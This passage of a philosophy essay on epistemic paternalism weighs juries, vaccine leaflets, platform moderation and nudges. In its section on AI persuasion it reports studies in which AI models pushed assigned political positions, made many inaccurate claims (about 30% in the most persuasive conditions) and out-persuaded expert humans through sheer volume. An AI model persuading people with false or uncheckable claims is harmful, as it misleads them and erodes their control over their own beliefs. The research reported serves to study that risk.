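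Mary's behaviour seems defensible, but largely because it is so mild. Sarah can argue back, ignore the articles or go home. The example gives little support to anyone who wants to hide evidence from people. It is also risky to say that bias weakens a person's claim to be left alone, because Ahlstrom-Vij thinks nearly everyone is biased, so nobody's claim would be secure. Croce acknowledges that there is also no clear boundary between people who are competent to direct their own inquiries and people who aren't. Children are an easy case, but Jerry the recruiter is a harder one, because he is an adult who can't see his own prejudice.

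Paternalism can also be insulting even when it works. Someone who manages what a colleague hears has decided that the colleague can't cope with the facts. Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers, such as when the police disbelieve a witness because of her accent. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, the collection introduced by Bernal and Axtell (2020), Aude Bandini criticises the assumption that patients who don't follow medical advice must have failed to understand it. A patient may have stopped taking a pill because it makes her too dizzy to work, which she knows better than her doctor does.

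Defenders reply that careful interventions can reduce this kind of injustice. Kate's anonymous CVs limit what Jerry can find out but give women fairer consideration. This is a good reason to interfere with people whose prejudices harm others, but a much weaker reason to manage the patient's beliefs, because her doctor needs to ask her a question instead.

### What the interferer has to know

Expertise in a subject doesn't make someone good at managing other people's beliefs about it. In another of Croce's examples, a leading mathematician advises a young colleague to work through a problem that others have already solved, so that he will understand it fully. A week later she forgets her advice and tells him the solution, without considering what he needs.

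An official who withholds evidence from thousands of people knows far less about them than the mathematician knows about her colleague. Imagine that a vaccine is safe but gives one child in fifty a high fever. A health agency expects parents to overreact to this risk, so it leaves the fever out of its leaflet, and as a result more parents correctly believe that the vaccine is safe. But when a vaccinated child wakes up with a fever that night, her parents may think she has meningitis or that the clinic used a contaminated batch. The omission has then made them less accurate about the cause of the fever, even though the agency was right about the vaccine.

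Such spillovers occur because people use the same fact to answer several questions. To predict them, the agency would need to know what parents already believe and what other questions they might want to answer. Hiding a fact can also happen to prevent mistakes that nobody foresaw. But if people usually draw sensible conclusions from evidence, hiding it will do more harm than good on the questions the agency hasn't considered. The problem gets worse when a policy involves several fields. An epidemiologist can judge which facts will mislead people about infection, but the same facts may affect their views on schools or the economy, which are outside her expertise.

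Spillovers matter less in a courtroom because the jury has one main question to answer. A juror who has a mistaken idea of the defendant's character but reaches the correct verdict has done what the court needed. Jurors can also look up whatever they like after the trial, whereas a government that hid the fevers a vaccine causes, to keep the public's beliefs about the vaccine accurate, would have to keep hiding them.

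### From a jury to a whole population

In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) accepts the argument about juries but opposes applying it to the public. Jurors don't choose their question, whereas other people's questions change as they learn. Simpson imagines a library visitor who wants to read about the Vietnam War. A well-read stranger sees an unreliable book on the shelf and hides it until she has gone. But she might have become interested in another aspect of the war, for which that book was a good place to start. The stranger could have found this out by talking to her.

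The state can't talk to everyone, and it can't assume that everyone should care about the same things. Simpson grants that people may have had a duty to learn something about COVID-19, but that doesn't mean they should have put it ahead of everything else they wanted to know. Officials are in no position to decide how each person should divide their attention.

Policies that affect many people have the advantage that researchers can test them. Croce notes that Ahlstrom-Vij designed his conditions for large-scale measures, where statistics can show how likely people are to benefit. A platform can randomly assign a million users to see a warning label and then survey them, but nobody can run a trial on whether Mary should invite Sarah to dinner. Someone who interferes with a whole population can therefore have better evidence about the average effect, although they know less about each person.

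Scale also makes mistakes more dangerous. Others can correct a person whose friend withheld the wrong fact, but if a ministry withholds it from everyone, they all make the same mistake and their agreement looks like confirmation. The ministry may also have hidden the evidence of the people most likely to expose the mistake, which was one of Mill's reasons for protecting free discussion.

Simpson warns that if a state builds a system for controlling information, people who want to misuse it will try to take it over. Lee Basham, another contributor to Bernal and Axtell's collection, argues that governments use crises to justify managing what people know, especially once the public no longer trusts them. Even well-meaning controllers get things wrong, as Facebook did when it removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made. For all these reasons, success in the courtroom is weak evidence that a state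 should interfere with the beliefs of a whole population.

### Reasons, nudges and restrictions

A platform can try to make its users' beliefs about cancer more accurate in several ways, which leave users with different amounts of control.

| Method | What the platform does with a false video | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Adds a label that links to the results of clinical trials | Watch the video, read the results and disagree |
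| Nudging | Ranks the video lower | Watch it, but only if she goes looking for it |
| Restricting content | Deletes the video | Look for it somewhere else |

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any option. A doctor might say that an operation has a 99% survival rate, rather than that 1% of patients die, because she knows the first wording will persuade more people. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that this wording gives the patient a reason, since the patient will correctly take it as an expert's recommendation. Kitsik replies that the patient can still object to how the doctor gave that reason. The doctor could have recommended the operation openly, stated the figures and explained her thinking, which would have left the patient with more control over the decision.

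Kitsik counts open persuasion as an alternative even when it is slower, costs more or works less well. For example, a court could teach jurors about their biases instead of hiding evidence from them, though the jurors might reach worse verdicts. If people could reasonably object to a nudge, that is a reason against it, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that reason.

Restriction can also leave people no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* gives the example of Jenny, a girl who believes whatever she reads. Her parents remove every book from the house except reliable histories. Jenny then forms true beliefs based on good evidence, and she may gain knowledge. But she still can't tell history from fantasy, so she will believe in unicorns once she reads about them at a library. Fratantonio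 is more optimistic that nudges could make people better at inquiry.

If researchers measured collective truth with a survey, Jenny's parents would get full credit for her accuracy, even though it would last only as long as they controlled what she read. Researchers could detect this dependence by testing people on material from outside the controlled environment.

### What AI persuasion adds

Giving people reasons seems like the most respectful way to improve their beliefs, because they can weigh the reasons for themselves. Experiments with AI systems test this idea, because these systems can produce reasons faster than anyone can check them.

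Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the most encouraging result in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with an AI model that responded to those reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people who believe conspiracy theories seem to respond to good evidence when it addresses their own reasons.

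The same technique can push people in other directions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for and measured how far people moved towards it on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values moved people less.

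But the models that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

| | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
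| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

In the conditions estimated to be the most persuasive, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

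The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So an honest AI might lose little persuasiveness by leaving out false claims, though it could have fewer claims to make.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

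| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups of persuaders, this number was closely correlated with how persuasive they were. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

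These results weaken the case for treating reasons as the safe alternative to nudges. Someone who hears 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes has no time to check them, so being given reasons leaves her with less control over her beliefs than one might expect. Neither set of experiments shows that AI makes people's beliefs more accurate. The researchers measured agreement with political positions they had chosen for the AI to defend. Other work has found that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as give them up.

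The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government that wanted to improve beliefs this way would probably have to keep talking to people, which makes their consent more important.

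### Consent, transparency and contestability

The simplest way to justify improving someone's beliefs is to get their consent. A person who asks a chatbot to find the flaws in her favourite theory has consented, so its reply isn't paternalistic. People can also consent to not knowing something, as patients in a blinded drug trial do when they agree not to be told which pill they are taking. A line in a platform's terms of service is much weaker consent, because few users read the terms and they have to accept all of them or leave.

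Where consent isn't practical, people should at least be able to find out that someone is interfering with their beliefs. A court doesn't tell jurors what it has excluded, but it publishes the rules of evidence, so anyone can find out what kinds of evidence juries don't hear. A platform could publish its ranking rules, and a health agency could explain which findings it leaves out of leaflets and where to read them. An AI persuader should make clear that it is an AI, who is paying for it and what it is trying to make people believe. If a method stops working once people know about it, they would probably object to it.

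When someone tries to improve people's beliefs without asking, those people also need a way to challenge the decision. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence can both argue about what the jury may hear, and a higher court can overturn the judge's ruling. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must generally tell its author why and consider a complaint. But readers, whose beliefs the platform is trying to improve, usually never learn that the post existed. Independent researchers with access to a record of demoted posts could raise objections on readers' behalf.

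Ahlstrom-Vij would expect overconfident people to refuse any optional help. A platform can partly address this problem by turning warning labels on for everyone and letting users switch them off. Most people will probably leave them on, and those who switch them off will have made their own decision about their own beliefs. A platform can go further with videos that tell parents to give their children bleach as a cure for autism, and delete them to protect the children, whether or not this improves what the parents believe.
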